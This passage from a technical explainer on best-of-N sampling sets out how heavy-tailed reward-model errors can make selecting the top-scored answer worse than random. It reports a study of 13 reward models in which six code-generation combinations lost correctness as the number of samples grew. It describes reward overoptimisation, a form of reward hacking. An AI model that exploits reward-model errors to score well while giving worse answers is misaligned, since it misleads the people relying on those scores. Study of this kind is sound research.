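Quality can fall as $N$ grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring answers are worse on average over part of the ranking. This depends on the reward model's errors. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, drawing more samples never lowers average quality. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to reflect an error than a very good answer, and selecting by score from enough samples becomes no better than picking at random. It can be even worse if the reward model's errors are largest on bad answers.

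Real reward models seldom failed in this way. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two answers, and correctness was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Starling-7B did best with only one answer, when there was nothing to choose between, and using it to choose among 32 was 16.5 points worse than taking the first answer.

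The researchers limited the number of samples for combinations that showed this problem in one half of the data, then tested the limit on the other half. This raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy and the measure based on the top scores were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help. On these tasks, reward models that did badly among the top-scored answers usually ranked answers badly overall.

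These results suggest that the complete reversals in the theoretical table are rare in practice, at least when answers are simply right or wrong. They are weaker evidence about a strong policy whose best answers are all correct and differ in more subtle ways. They also don't show what would happen with many more samples. If a reward model's errors affect only the top thousandth of answers, a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of including an affected answer, while a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance.
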